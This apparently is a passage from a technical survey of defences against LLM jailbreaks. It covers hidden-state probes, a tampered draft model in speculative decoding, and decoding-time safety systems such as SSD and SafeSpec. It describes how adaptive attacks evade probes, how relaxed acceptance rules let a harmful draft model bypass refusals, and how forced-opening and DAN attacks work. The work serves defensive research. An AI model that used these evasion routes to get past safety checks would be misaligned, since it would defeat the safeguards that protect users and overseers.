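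Liu and colleagues found that the best depth for detecting a harmful prompt depends on how the prompt is disguised. In Qwen3-4B, plainly harmful prompts generally became easier to detect in deeper layers, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for jailbreaks. But when a prefix presented the request as fiction, detection worked in early layers and mostly failed in the final ones. Text added after the request mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. The best depth also varies by model. Azov and colleagues' detector, SALLIE, averages scores over a range of layers. For text, they selected the first half of the network in two models and the second half in a third.

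Sentinel's accuracy on three sets of disguised harmful prompts was 96% to 98% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, Liu and colleagues trained it on a narrow contrast between 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 pleasant descriptions of home life, and combining layers did not make up for this unrepresentative data. On a more varied set that included tweets, its accuracy was 84%, about what it would have scored by flagging every text, since about 84% were harmful. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 96% of the harmless texts.

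*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a different use for classifiers at each layer. If a layer's classifier gives a high probability of a jailbreak, the model skips that layer's output. Of 100 jailbreaks, 22 still succeeded, compared with 39 when the model skipped only the layer's attention. Selective layer skipping helped block harmful answers here, but according to the paper, an attack with a weak effect on many layers could avoid triggering any of the classifiers.

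### Attacks adapted to the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for a prompt that both evades it and gets a harmful answer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes such attacks on several detectors that read hidden states. The attacker adds the detector's score to what the search minimises, which favours prompts whose hidden states look harmless.

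Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their probes this way, with a search that combined fluent framing sentences and rejected any prompt the probe would block. The layer-16 probe had blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of 300 adapted prompts. When both probes were used together, the attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 74% with no defence.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the layer-16 probe blocked more of the attacked prompts, 48 of 100, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway. With no defence, the search had succeeded on only one of the 48 requests.

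A separate guard model was more effective against the same kind of search on Vicuna, reducing attack success from 74% to 3%. It gave little protection against requests rewritten by a language model, which succeeded 19% of the time with the guard and 22% without it.

Sentinel was harder to evade than a detector that used a single layer. Liu and colleagues tested both against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked and could adjust a string of characters after the request. Against one layer, the attack always succeeded, after an average of 13.1 steps. Against several layers, changes that lowered the score at one depth often raised it at another, but the attack still succeeded in up to 58% of cases. They report that the attack failed when they required the prompt's hidden states to stay close to those of a refused request, but this is weak evidence of security, since a real attacker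 has no reason to accept that restriction.

None of these experiments attacked EEG-Defender's own voting rule. Using 24 layers should make it harder to evade than a single probe, but on Vicuna a prompt passes if only 12 of them classify it as harmless. The later of these 24 layers may be the easiest to mislead, because jailbreaks already move closer to the harmless reference point as they pass through the network.

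## Can an unsafe draft model change what speculative decoding outputs?

In speculative decoding, the small draft model can supply most of the tokens that the user reads. It may have had weaker refusal training than the target model, or an attacker may have tampered with it. The exact acceptance rule keeps such a draft model from changing the refusal rate, but relaxed rules can let its preferences affect the output. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) paired a target model with a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers and found no effect on safety. However, theory predicts no effect in the setting it tested, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of relaxed rules in a setting where they could affect safety.

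### The exact acceptance rule

At a given position in the answer, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to token $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for it. The draft model draws a token $x$ from $q$. The rule of Leviathan and colleagues then has two steps:

1. Keep $x$ with probability $\min\big(1,\, p(x)/q(x)\big)$.
2. If $x$ fails this test, discard it along with everything drafted after it, and draw a replacement from

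$$p'(x) = \frac{\max\big(0,\, p(x)-q(x)\big)}{\sum_z \max\big(0,\, p(z)-q(z)\big)}.$$

The first step rejects some of the tokens that the draft model proposes more often than the target model would, and the second adds tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.

To see that the output follows $p$, add up the two ways in which a token $x$ can appear. It appears as an accepted draft with probability

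$$q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big).$$

Summing this over all tokens gives the overall acceptance rate, $\beta = \sum_z \min(p(z), q(z))$, so the rule rejects a draft with probability $1-\beta$. The denominator of $p'$ is also $1-\beta$, because $\max(0, p-q)$ equals $p - \min(p,q)$ and the probabilities in $p$ add up to 1. The token therefore appears as a replacement with probability

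$$(1-\beta)\,p'(x) = p(x) - \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big).$$

The two probabilities add up to $p(x)$, which does not depend on $q$. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) extends the argument from one token to a whole answer. The next token follows the target's distribution given any text so far, whether it is an accepted draft token, a replacement or the extra token that the target supplies after accepting a full draft. Every possible answer is therefore as likely as it would be from the target alone.

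The proof also covers drafts from a shortened version of the target model, such as Elhoushi and colleagues' early-exit drafts. A layer-skipping model that gives more harmful answers than the original could therefore serve as a draft model without making the final output more harmful, provided the full network processes the prompt and checks every token.

### A draft model that prefers to comply

Suppose a user sends a harmful request and the answer can begin only with "I" (as in "I cannot help") or "Sure". This is a simplification, but the first few tokens largely determine whether current models refuse. The target model refuses with probability 0.9 and the draft model with probability 0.1.

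| First token | Target, $p$ | Draft, $q$ | Chance of keeping it if drafted | Appears as accepted draft | Appears as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "Sure" 90% of the time, but the acceptance rule keeps only one in nine of those proposals. Every replacement is "I", because it is the only token that is more probable under the target model than under the draft model. The system therefore refuses 90% of the time, as the target model would alone.

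The disagreement slows generation, since the rule accepts only 20% of the drafts. If acceptance stayed that low, a system drafting five tokens at a time would produce 1.25 tokens per run of the target, compared with 3.69 at an acceptance rate of 80%. If each run of the draft model also took 5% as long as a run of the target, the time spent drafting would cancel the speedup. In practice the slowdown might last only a few tokens, because the draft model would probably continue a refusal that had already begun.

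Disagreement between the draft and target models lowers the acceptance rate, so some systems use that rate as a danger signal. The rate can also leak private information, because the sizes of encrypted network packets depend on how many drafted tokens the target accepts at each step. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used these sizes to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy in four systems.

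The guarantee holds only if $q$ is the distribution from which the drafted token was actually drawn. If a faulty component always proposed "Sure" but reported a probability of 0.1 for it, the ratio $p/q$ would be 1 and the rule would keep "Sure" every time. Serving software normally draws the token itself from the draft model's probabilities, so an attacker who altered only the model's weights could not create this mismatch, although a programming error could.

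Errors can also arise when a server handles several requests together. The number of accepted draft tokens may differ between requests, and if the software then misaligns the requests' token positions or KV caches, the output will change.

### Relaxed rules

If the system replaced the exact rule with a simpler one that accepts any drafted token whose target probability exceeds 0.09, both "I" and "Sure" would pass in the example, so the system would accept every draft. The output would then follow the draft model, and the refusal rate would fall from 90% to 10%.

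A rule of this kind is in use. *Medusa* (2024), a system that uses draft heads, introduced typical acceptance as an alternative to the exact rule. In the version that vLLM's *typical acceptance sampler* implements (vLLM is a widely used open program for serving language models), the software keeps a drafted token if

$$p(x) > \min\big(\epsilon,\; \delta\, e^{-H}\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the target's distribution, a measure of how unsure the target is, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are settings. With $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the target in the example has an entropy of 0.325. The second term is then 0.22, and the threshold is 0.09. If the target instead spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the threshold would fall to 0.015 and all 20 would pass. The idea is to accept any token that is reasonable for the target, even if it is not the target's favourite.

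The rule ignores the draft model's probabilities, so it can't correct for a draft model that proposes "Sure" too often. When it rejects a token, vLLM's sampler substitutes the target's most likely one. Behaviour therefore changes sharply at the threshold. If the target's probability for "Sure" were 0.08, the software would replace "Sure" with "I" every time, and the system would refuse more reliably than the target alone. At 0.10, the system would comply as often as the draft model proposes "Sure", which is 90% of the time.

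The danger is therefore greatest for requests that the target usually refuses but sometimes answers, as with a partly successful jailbreak. An attacker who can resend the same prompt would eventually get a harmful answer from the exact system too. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. Under the relaxed rule, the first attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and users who were not trying to attack the model would get a harmful answer just as often.

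Leviathan and colleagues describe a milder relaxation, which they call lenience. It multiplies $q(x)$ by a number $l$ between 0 and 1 before the comparison, so a drafted token is accepted with probability $\min(1, p(x)/(l\,q(x)))$. This limits each token's probability to at most $1/l$ times its probability under the target. In their translation tests, with an 11-billion-parameter target and a 77-million-parameter draft model, generation was 2.5, 3.1, 3.6 and 5 times as fast as ordinary decoding when $l$ was 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

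This cap protects firm refusals fairly well. If the target would output "Sure" once in a thousand answers, a system with $l = 0.1$ would output it at most once in a hundred. The cap does little to protect refusals of borderline requests. It also applies to each token separately, so it weakens as an answer gets longer. With $l = 0.5$, a particular ten-token opening could become up to 1,024 times as likely.

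A system can also let the draft model influence the output by checking its proposals against a blend of the two models' distributions. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) proves that the output then follows the blended distribution. The proof is the one above, with the blended distribution in place of $p$. The following table applies all these rules to the same request.

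| Acceptance rule | Drafts accepted | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20% | 90% |
| Lenience, $l = 0.5$ | 30% | 80% |
| Lenience, $l = 0.1$ | 100% | 10% |
| Target probability above 0.09 | 100% | 10% |
| Exact check against an equal blend of the two models | 60% | 50% |

All of these figures apply to a draft model that refuses much less often than its target. If the two models refused equally often, only the threshold rule would change the refusal rate in this example, and only if one of the tokens fell below the threshold. A safer draft model could raise the refusal rate.

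*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) lists relaxed acceptance rules in two current serving libraries, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and the open-source SGLang. It also describes SPRINTER, a research system in which a separate verifier checks each draft and the target model runs only when the verifier rejects one. If such a verifier accepted "Sure", the target would not run at that point and so could not reject it.

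Modular's documentation for its serving software lists typical acceptance as a setting, along with an option to relax acceptance only for a model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before its answer. A draft model that helps write this reasoning could steer the target towards compliance, because the target bases the first token of its answer on the reasoning. This could happen even though the push towards refusal that Weng and colleagues measured comes mostly after the reasoning, where acceptance is not relaxed.

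### Why the rules coincide at temperature zero

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the target's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and at zero the model always picks that token.

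In the example, the target at temperature zero gives "I" a probability of 1 and "Sure" a probability of 0, while the draft model always proposes "Sure". The exact rule accepts "Sure" with probability $0/1 = 0$, so it always replaces it with "I". The threshold rule also rejects "Sure", because 0 is less than 0.09, and vLLM's sampler then replaces it with "I" too. If the draft model had proposed "I", both rules would have kept it. Every token has a target probability of either 0 or 1, so any threshold between them gives the same result as the exact rule.

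This holds only if the software adjusts the probabilities for temperature before it applies the threshold. Some relaxed rules for temperature zero use the original probabilities instead. The version in TensorRT-LLM, as Sharma describes it, accepts a drafted token if

$$p(x) > \alpha\, p(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the target's top token and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. (It is not the acceptance rate, for which the same letter is common.) With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold in the example is 0.09 and "Sure" passes. The target alone would refuse every time, whereas this system would comply every time.

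A setting of 0.1 is very loose. With $\alpha = 0.8$, "Sure" would pass only if its probability under the target were almost as high as that of "I", for example 0.45 compared with 0.55. Sharma used output probabilities from Qwen3 models to calculate how far a draft model can differ from its target before the software might reject its top token. Relaxed rules increased this tolerance substantially, especially where the target's top token was only slightly more likely than the next. For harmful requests, those would be the cases where the target is almost as likely to comply as to refuse.

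### Testing a harmful draft model

Kadadekar tested speculative decoding at temperature zero in vLLM. The main experiment produced 16,783 samples from three pairs of small models, whose targets were Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The 953 prompts included 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks. The rest tested social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge.

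In a further 48,072 samples, Kadadekar tested variations, including a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers. Kadadekar made this model from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by direct preference optimization on 12,800 pairs of answers, with the labels reversed so that training favored the worse answer. On its own, it refused 2% of AdvBench requests, while the ordinary draft model refused 93%. The target model was an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

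The table shows how often two set-ups gave outputs that matched byte for byte.

| Comparison | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Speculative decoding and the target alone | 2,592 of 2,859 (90.66%) |
| Harmful draft model and ordinary draft model | 4,006 of 4,006 |
| Draft model stored with 4-bit weights and ordinary draft model | 4,006 of 4,006 |
| Two different random seeds | 12,018 of 12,018 |
| Two 16-bit number formats, bf16 and fp16 | 36% to 53%, depending on the model pair |

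The system's output was byte-for-byte identical with the ordinary draft model and the harmful one. With either draft, it refused 79% of the AdvBench requests, the same rate as the target model alone. The ordinary draft model apparently refused more often than the target, but this did not affect the output, because an exact acceptance rule prevents a draft model from making the output either more cautious or more harmful.

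The 4,006 samples come from only 953 different prompts. Kadadekar ran all 953 under two acceptance settings, and also ran 420 of them at five draft lengths. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero adds little new information, so the sample is less varied than 4,006 different prompts would be.

The perfect match would also be more convincing with evidence that the harmful draft model was really in use, because a configuration error that loaded the ordinary draft model both times would have produced the same result. On harmful requests, the target model should have rejected many more of the harmful draft's proposals than the ordinary draft's. Kadadekar recorded acceptance rates but does not compare them for the two drafts.

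### Why some outputs differed

In theory, speculative decoding at temperature zero should give exactly the text the target would generate alone. Yet 9.34% of outputs differed, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the fp16 format, for instance, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice leaves 2,048 unchanged, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. The hardware may add numbers in a different order when the target checks several tokens in one pass than when it generates them one at a time. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the target picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

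vLLM's own guide, *Speculative Decoding*, gives the same warning. It describes the method as lossless only up to the precision of the hardware, and notes that changes in batch size can also alter outputs. The bf16 results fit this explanation, since bf16 stores fewer digits than fp16 and changed between 47% and 64% of the outputs. Kadadekar did not isolate rounding from other possible causes, which a run with 32-bit numbers could have helped to do.

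Of the 267 outputs that differed from the target's, only 10 received a different safety label. Even if all 10 had changed from safe to unsafe, the safety rate across the 1,404 comparisons on safety prompts would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points. Switching to bf16 raised some safety scores and lowered others, by at most 2.7 points. Most of these labels came from a program that searches the text for fixed patterns, although a language model also judged the answers in the main experiment.

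Kadadekar's formal test of equivalence adds less than this direct count. To pass, a comparison had to show with enough confidence that the safety rates with and without speculative decoding were within 3 percentage points of each other. The difference also had to be small on Cohen's $h$, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The largest effect size for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, where the refusal rate fell from 79% to 78%. Kadadekar set the cutoff at 0.1 after seeing the data, which would normally be a serious weakness, but it hardly matters here because 0.024 is also far below 0.2, the conventional boundary for a small effect.

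The 3-point requirement is the bigger problem. Of 27 comparisons in the main experiment, 25 reportedly passed, and in the other two both rates were 100%. But the confidence intervals Kadadekar gives for AdvBench imply 200 answers per set-up. With that many answers and a refusal rate of 79%, the usual 90% interval for a difference between two groups extends 6.7 points either way, which is too wide to fit within 3 points even if the observed difference were zero. Kadadekar also states that each comparison could detect only differences of 7.4 to 8.3 points or more. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would give a narrower interval, but the test script Kadadekar describes uses only the totals.

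### Larger models and higher temperatures

Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama target model with an 8-billion-parameter draft model. The system refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests, but Kadadekar never ran the 70B model alone, so this rate has no baseline. The reported interval of 81% to 86% treats the 700 answers as independent, although they came from 100 prompts. An interval based on 100 prompts would be about 76% to 90%.

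The small size of the other target models is a minor concern for the exact rule, because the proof does not depend on model size or temperature. Testing larger systems and higher temperatures is mainly needed to catch software errors and rounding effects that could build up over long answers.

Unlike the exact rule, relaxed rules have no proof that the draft model can't change the output distribution. Kadadekar supposedly used typical acceptance, a relaxed rule, in half of the main comparison and found no significant change in safety there. Only 2 to 4 of 953 prompts per model pair received a different label. But the comparison ran at temperature zero, where typical acceptance normally gives the same result as the exact rule. It is also unclear whether the software used typical acceptance at all. Kadadekar selected it with an option called "probabilistic", which could equally describe the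 exact rule, and reports no values for $\epsilon$ or $\delta$.

Kadadekar did not test tree methods, in which the draft model proposes several alternative continuations at once. Sharma describes the simplest version at temperature zero, where the system keeps a branch only where it contains the target's top token, so the output should again match the target's. Medusa, however, can combine a tree with typical acceptance. At temperatures above zero, this combination gives a harmful draft model more than one chance to propose a token that passes the acceptance threshold.

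Kadadekar looked for other comparisons of safety with and without speculative decoding, in sources including the original papers, Medusa and the test suites of the main serving programs. The only example was *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), which changes the acceptance process to make answers safer. There also appear to be no published safety measurements for speculative cascades, which keep the small model's token whenever it is good enough under a separate rule. These cascades depart from the target's distribution by design, so the exact rule's guarantee does not cover them.

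The missing experiment would be fairly simple. It would run speculative decoding with Kadadekar's harmful draft model at a temperature of 1, using typical acceptance with stated thresholds, and compare the rate of harmful responses with that of the target alone. The prompts should include jailbreaks that the target refuses only some of the time, because the threshold rule would block most harmful openings on requests it refuses firmly. About 700 prompts per set-up would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 85%. A second run with the ordinary draft model would show whether the problem arises in normal use or only after tampering.

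## Safety decisions inside the draft-and-verify loop: SSD and SafeSpec

Speculative decoding checks every drafted token, and two recent systems use that step to make safety decisions. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD) lets a small, safety-trained draft model influence the answer, and increases that influence when the draft model disagrees with the large one. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the large model rate whole drafted segments for safety and discard those that fail. SSD reduced the success rate of a forced-opening attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34% to 6%. SafeSpec reduced the average success rate of seven jailbreak methods against Qwen3-32B from 65% to 7%, and still ran about twice as fast as the large model alone on harmless problems.

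SSD and SafeSpec both deliberately change the target model's output distribution. This lets them refuse requests that the target would answer, but it also removes the protection that the exact acceptance rule gives against an unsafe draft model.

### Relaxed acceptance and the first few tokens

Changing the distribution can also make a system less safe, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, found for six relaxed acceptance rules, one of them a speculative cascade. Their draft models were ordinary small chat models that nobody had tampered with. Jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone and 89.5% of the time against its 1-billion-parameter draft model. To measure how much of the target's performance survives when the two work together, Zhang and colleagues calculate

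$$\text{retention} = \frac{x - x_{\text{draft}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{draft}}},$$

where $x$ is a score for which higher is better. Averaged over the relaxed rules and their settings, the Llama system retained 92% of the target's advantage on GSM8K but only 68% on jailbreaks, which corresponds to a jailbreak success rate of about 34%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 10.5% to about 26%. A developer who checked only maths accuracy could miss this.

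Relaxed acceptance may not explain the whole rise for Llama. Even the exact rule kept only 91% of the advantage on jailbreaks, which corresponds to a jailbreak success rate of about 16%. In theory it should have matched the target's 8.5%, so rounding or a software difference may have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much a single token at each position could change the final score. For maths and coding, the effect was spread across the answer, but for jailbreaks it was concentrated in the first few tokens. Their remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first few tokens and the relaxed rule to the rest. One exact token was enough for the Qwen pair, while the Llama pair needed four. This raised the Llama pair's retention on jailbreaks by 32 percentage points, to about the level of the target alone, with almost no loss of speed. These averages are approximate, since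 for one rule the reported gain would put the share of failed attacks above 100%.

SecureSD can at best restore the target's own refusals. SSD and SafeSpec aim to improve on them.

### How SSD blends two models

SSD defends against prefilling attacks, which force an answer to open with harmful text. It uses TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuned with a method from Qi and colleagues that teaches a model to stop even after a harmful opening. The fine-tuned model can then steer larger models without retraining them, provided they share its vocabulary.

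At each position, SSD gives token $x$ the score

$$F(x) = P_M(x) + \alpha\,\big[P_m(x) - P_M(x)\big],$$

where $P_M$ and $P_m$ are the large and small models' probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ the score follows the large model, and with $\alpha = 1$ it follows the small one. The formula comes from *SafeDecoding* (2024), which blends a model with a copy of itself fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. That copy is as large as the original, so it adds computation. SSD's safe model is small enough to serve as the draft model too. It drafts three tokens at a time, and the software keeps each one that is also the blend's top choice.

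A single value of $\alpha$ did not work well. A large value damaged maths performance, because the small model is bad at maths, while a small value did not stop the attack. SSD therefore switches between two schemes, which use different values of $\alpha$ and different rules for which tokens the system may choose.

The utility scheme, called Intersection, favours tokens that both models rank highly. Let $V_M(k)$ and $V_m(k)$ be the models' top $k$ tokens. The software finds the smallest $k$ for which the two lists share at least $c$ tokens, and it chooses among

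$$S = \begin{cases} V_M(k) \cap V_m(k) & \text{if this includes one of the large model's top few tokens} \\ V_M(c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The safety scheme, Union, chooses among $U = V_M(c) \cup V_m(c)$, so the small model can introduce tokens that the large model ranks low. The developers set $c$ to 10. For the Llama 2 models, they set $\alpha$ to 0.3 in Intersection and 0.8 in Union.

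For example, suppose an answer has been forced to open with "Here is how to get in." and only four tokens can follow. Let $c$ be 2, and let "the top few" mean only the large model's most probable token.

| Next token | Large model | Small model | Intersection score, α = 0.3 | Union score, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| "Start" | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
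| "But" | 0.06 | 0.30 | Not available | 0.25 |
| "Sorry" | 0.04 | 0.60 | Not available | 0.49 |

The models' top-three lists have only "Start" and "But" in common. "First", the large model's most likely token, is not on both lists, so Intersection falls back on the large model's top two tokens and picks "First", which continues the harmful answer. Union picks "Sorry". Raising $\alpha$ to 0.8 within Intersection would not have helped, because "Sorry" was not among the choices.

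### The match ratio

SSD decides which scheme to use from how often the small model's drafts survive. It divides the answer into bins of $b$ tokens and calculates a match ratio for each bin:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{n \in \text{bin } i} I(n).$$

$I(n)$ is 1 if the small model drafted token $n$ and the blend accepted it, and 0 otherwise. The ratio should be high on a harmless request, because both models usually comply. It falls when an attack succeeds, because the large model complies while the small one drafts a refusal.

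The developers used bins of seven tokens and an initial threshold of 0.6. If the blend accepts five of seven tokens, the ratio is 0.71 and SSD uses Intersection for the next bin. If it accepts four, the ratio is 0.57 and SSD uses Union. (The paper's pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, but its text is clear.)

SSD always begins with Intersection and cannot switch to Union until the eighth token. By then a jailbroken model has usually begun to comply, so the small model must be able to switch to a refusal partway through a response.

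The threshold also falls by 0.1 after each bin in which the scheme stays the same, because the two models tend to agree more as an answer goes on. The threshold reaches zero after six bins of Intersection, or 42 tokens. After that, SSD can switch to Union only if the blend rejects every draft in a bin, so SSD offers little protection against an answer that turns harmful late.

Union also affects the ratio that controls it. It gives the small model most of the weight, so the blend will tend to accept more of that model's drafts, which can send SSD back to Intersection after seven tokens. This does little harm if the large model continues the refusal already begun.

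### What SSD achieved

The main test used 330 harmful requests and forced each answer to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives percentages for the results with 20-token openings, which another language model judged, and for scores on GSM8K's maths problems. "Fine-tuned" means that the developers trained the large model itself to recover from harmful openings. The small model was TinyLlama in the first three rows and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in the last.

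| Large model | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuned | SSD | GSM8K, no defence | Fine-tuned | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.24 | 4.50 | 5.76 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.42 | – | 5.45 | 32.3 | – | 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.79 | 26.67 | 10.30 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.84 | 1.52 | 5.85 | 81.8 | 10.3 | 75.2 |

SSD greatly reduced attack success on every model. SafeDecoding, tested on the first three, hardly changed it. SafeDecoding adjusts only the first few tokens, and its safe copy never learned to recover from a harmful opening. With 40-token openings, SSD's attack success rates rose to 8–15% on the first three models.

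The fine-tuned models are a weak baseline on GSM8K. Llama-3.1's fall from 81.8% to 10.3% suggests that fine-tuning badly damaged its general ability, which more careful fine-tuning might avoid. With SSD, each model lost between 8% and 18% of its undefended score. The scores measure word overlap with a reference solution, which is a poor test of whether an answer is correct.

SSD's results against jailbreaks were less favourable. On Vicuna, SSD reduced PAIR's success rate from 80% to 18%. It reduced the rate from 86% to 10% for GCG, which adds an optimised string to the request, and from 58% to 8% for DeepInception, which hides the request in nested stories. SafeDecoding reduced all three rates to 4% or less. SSD's developers suspect that it did worse because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates were 20% or lower even without a defence.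 SSD reduced GCG's rate from 20% to 6% but left PAIR's at 4%.

SSD caused few additional false refusals. Llama-2-7B refused 20.0% of XSTest's harmless questions without a defence, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding, according to a language-model judge.

The speed gains were modest for the smaller models. Time per token fell by 8% with Vicuna, 11% with Llama-2-7B and 29% with Llama-2-13B, making the 13B model about 1.4 times as fast. The comparison does not include ordinary speculative decoding with the same models, so it does not show how much the safety features slow decoding.

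The paper's table of different settings gives SSD's attack success rate on Llama-2-7B at its default setting as 4.50%, not 5.76%. The 4.50% looks like a copying error, because both it and the harm score beside it are identical to the fine-tuned model's results in the main table.

### What a low match ratio can mean

A low match ratio shows that the models disagree, but not which one is safer or why they disagree. On a hard maths problem, a weak small model may draft the wrong numbers. SSD could then switch to Union and give that model 80% of the weight when its predictions are least reliable. On average, maths problems had clearly higher match ratios than harmful requests, but the experiments do not show how many individual problems triggered the switch. Such switches could explain some of the lost accuracy on GSM8K.

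An unsafe small model would be more dangerous here than under the exact rule. In the earlier example, the draft model prefers "Sure" to "I" by 0.9 to 0.1, and the target prefers the reverse. The exact rule preserved the target's refusal rate, but in Union "I" scores 0.26 and "Sure" scores 0.74, so the system complies. Disagreement between the models gives the unsafe one more influence. The first seven tokens would still come from Intersection, where the target has most of the weight, so the answer might start as a refusal and then switch to compliance.

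SSD therefore depends on the small model's safety more than ordinary speculative decoding does. A developer would need to test the small model thoroughly and protect its weights as carefully as the target model's.

### Subtracting out the small model's weakness

SecDecoding, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, separates a safety disagreement from a difference in ability by using two small models. One is an ordinary model, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests. Both are about equally bad at maths, so a difference between them should mostly reflect the safety training. SecDecoding adds this difference to the target's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

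$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t^{\text{target}} + \alpha_t\,\big(z_t^{\text{safe}} - z_t^{\text{base}}\big), \qquad \alpha_t = 10\,\big(1 - e^{-10 d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05(t-1)}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the total difference between the small models' probabilities for a list of words associated with refusing or agreeing. If the models give these words the same probabilities, $\alpha_t$ is zero and the target is unaffected. If $d_t$ is 0.1, $\alpha_t$ is 6.3 at the first token and 2.3 by the 21st.

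Across seven attacks, SecDecoding reduced average success from 88% to 8% on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and from 90% to 12% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both with their safety training removed. A further attack, DAN, which tells the model to play a character without rules, still succeeded 40% of the time on the Qwen2 model and 44% on the Llama 3 model. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the first 32 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so an answer that apologised and then complied would have counted as safe.

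Without speculative decoding, SecDecoding made the Qwen model run at 0.68 times its normal speed and the Llama model at 0.32 times. With the safe small model as the draft model, Qwen ran at 1.51 times its normal speed and Llama at 1.00 times. Wang and colleagues call this acceleration lossless, but it can preserve only the distribution that SecDecoding has adjusted, not the target model's original one.

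Root Defense (RDS) needs no second language model. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier on hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts, then use it to rank the target model's most likely next tokens. Counterintuitively, RDS selects the token with the highest harmfulness score. In early tests, refusals of harmful requests scored higher than compliant answers, perhaps because a refusal's hidden state keeps more of the model's representation of the request as harmful.

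Ranking the tokens requires a hidden state for each candidate, which a draft head predicts so that the whole network doesn't have to run once per candidate. On Vicuna-7B, RDS reduced the average share of harmful requests answered from 42.3% to 5.3% and raised speed from 42 to 73 tokens per second. Without the draft head, it ran at 21 tokens per second. As Zeng and colleagues describe the method, the predicted state of the chosen token also becomes the starting point for the next token, with no check by the full model. RDS would then be drafting without verification, and the target's protection would be weaker than in SSD or SecDecoding. RDS also cannot refuse if none of the top candidates leads to a refusal.

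### SafeSpec judges whole segments

SSD and SecDecoding intervene one token at a time, but a single token is often weak evidence of whether an answer is harmful. SafeSpec works with segments, usually one line of the model's reasoning or answer. It builds on SpecReason, in which the target model scores each drafted segment for quality and keeps those that score well. This test is much looser than the exact rule, so the target may accept a segment that it would almost never have written itself.

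SafeSpec adds a safety score:

1. The draft model writes the next segment.
2. The target processes the segment followed by a prompt that asks for a quality rating from 0 to 9. The most likely digit is the quality score.
3. In the same pass, a small classifier called the safety head reads the target's last-layer hidden state at the end of the segment, before the rating prompt begins. It outputs a safety score between 0 and 1.
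4. If the safety score is below 0.4, the system discards the segment, adds a reflection prompt and tries again.
5. If the segment passes the safety check but its quality score is below 9, the target rewrites it. Otherwise, the system keeps it.

The head has about 13 million parameters for Qwen3-32B and, like a probe, adds almost no computation. Xu and colleagues trained it on partial answers to harmful and harmless requests, labeled by an 8-billion-parameter guard model. They kept the target model frozen.

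In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, heads at layers 16 and 32 allowed fewer attacks to succeed (5% and 4% on average) than a head at the last layer (7%), but caused slightly more false refusals. With the head at layer 4, the rate was 16%. The signal SafeSpec needs is therefore available a quarter of the way through the network, much as it was for the probes that read prompts.

### Rollback and resampling

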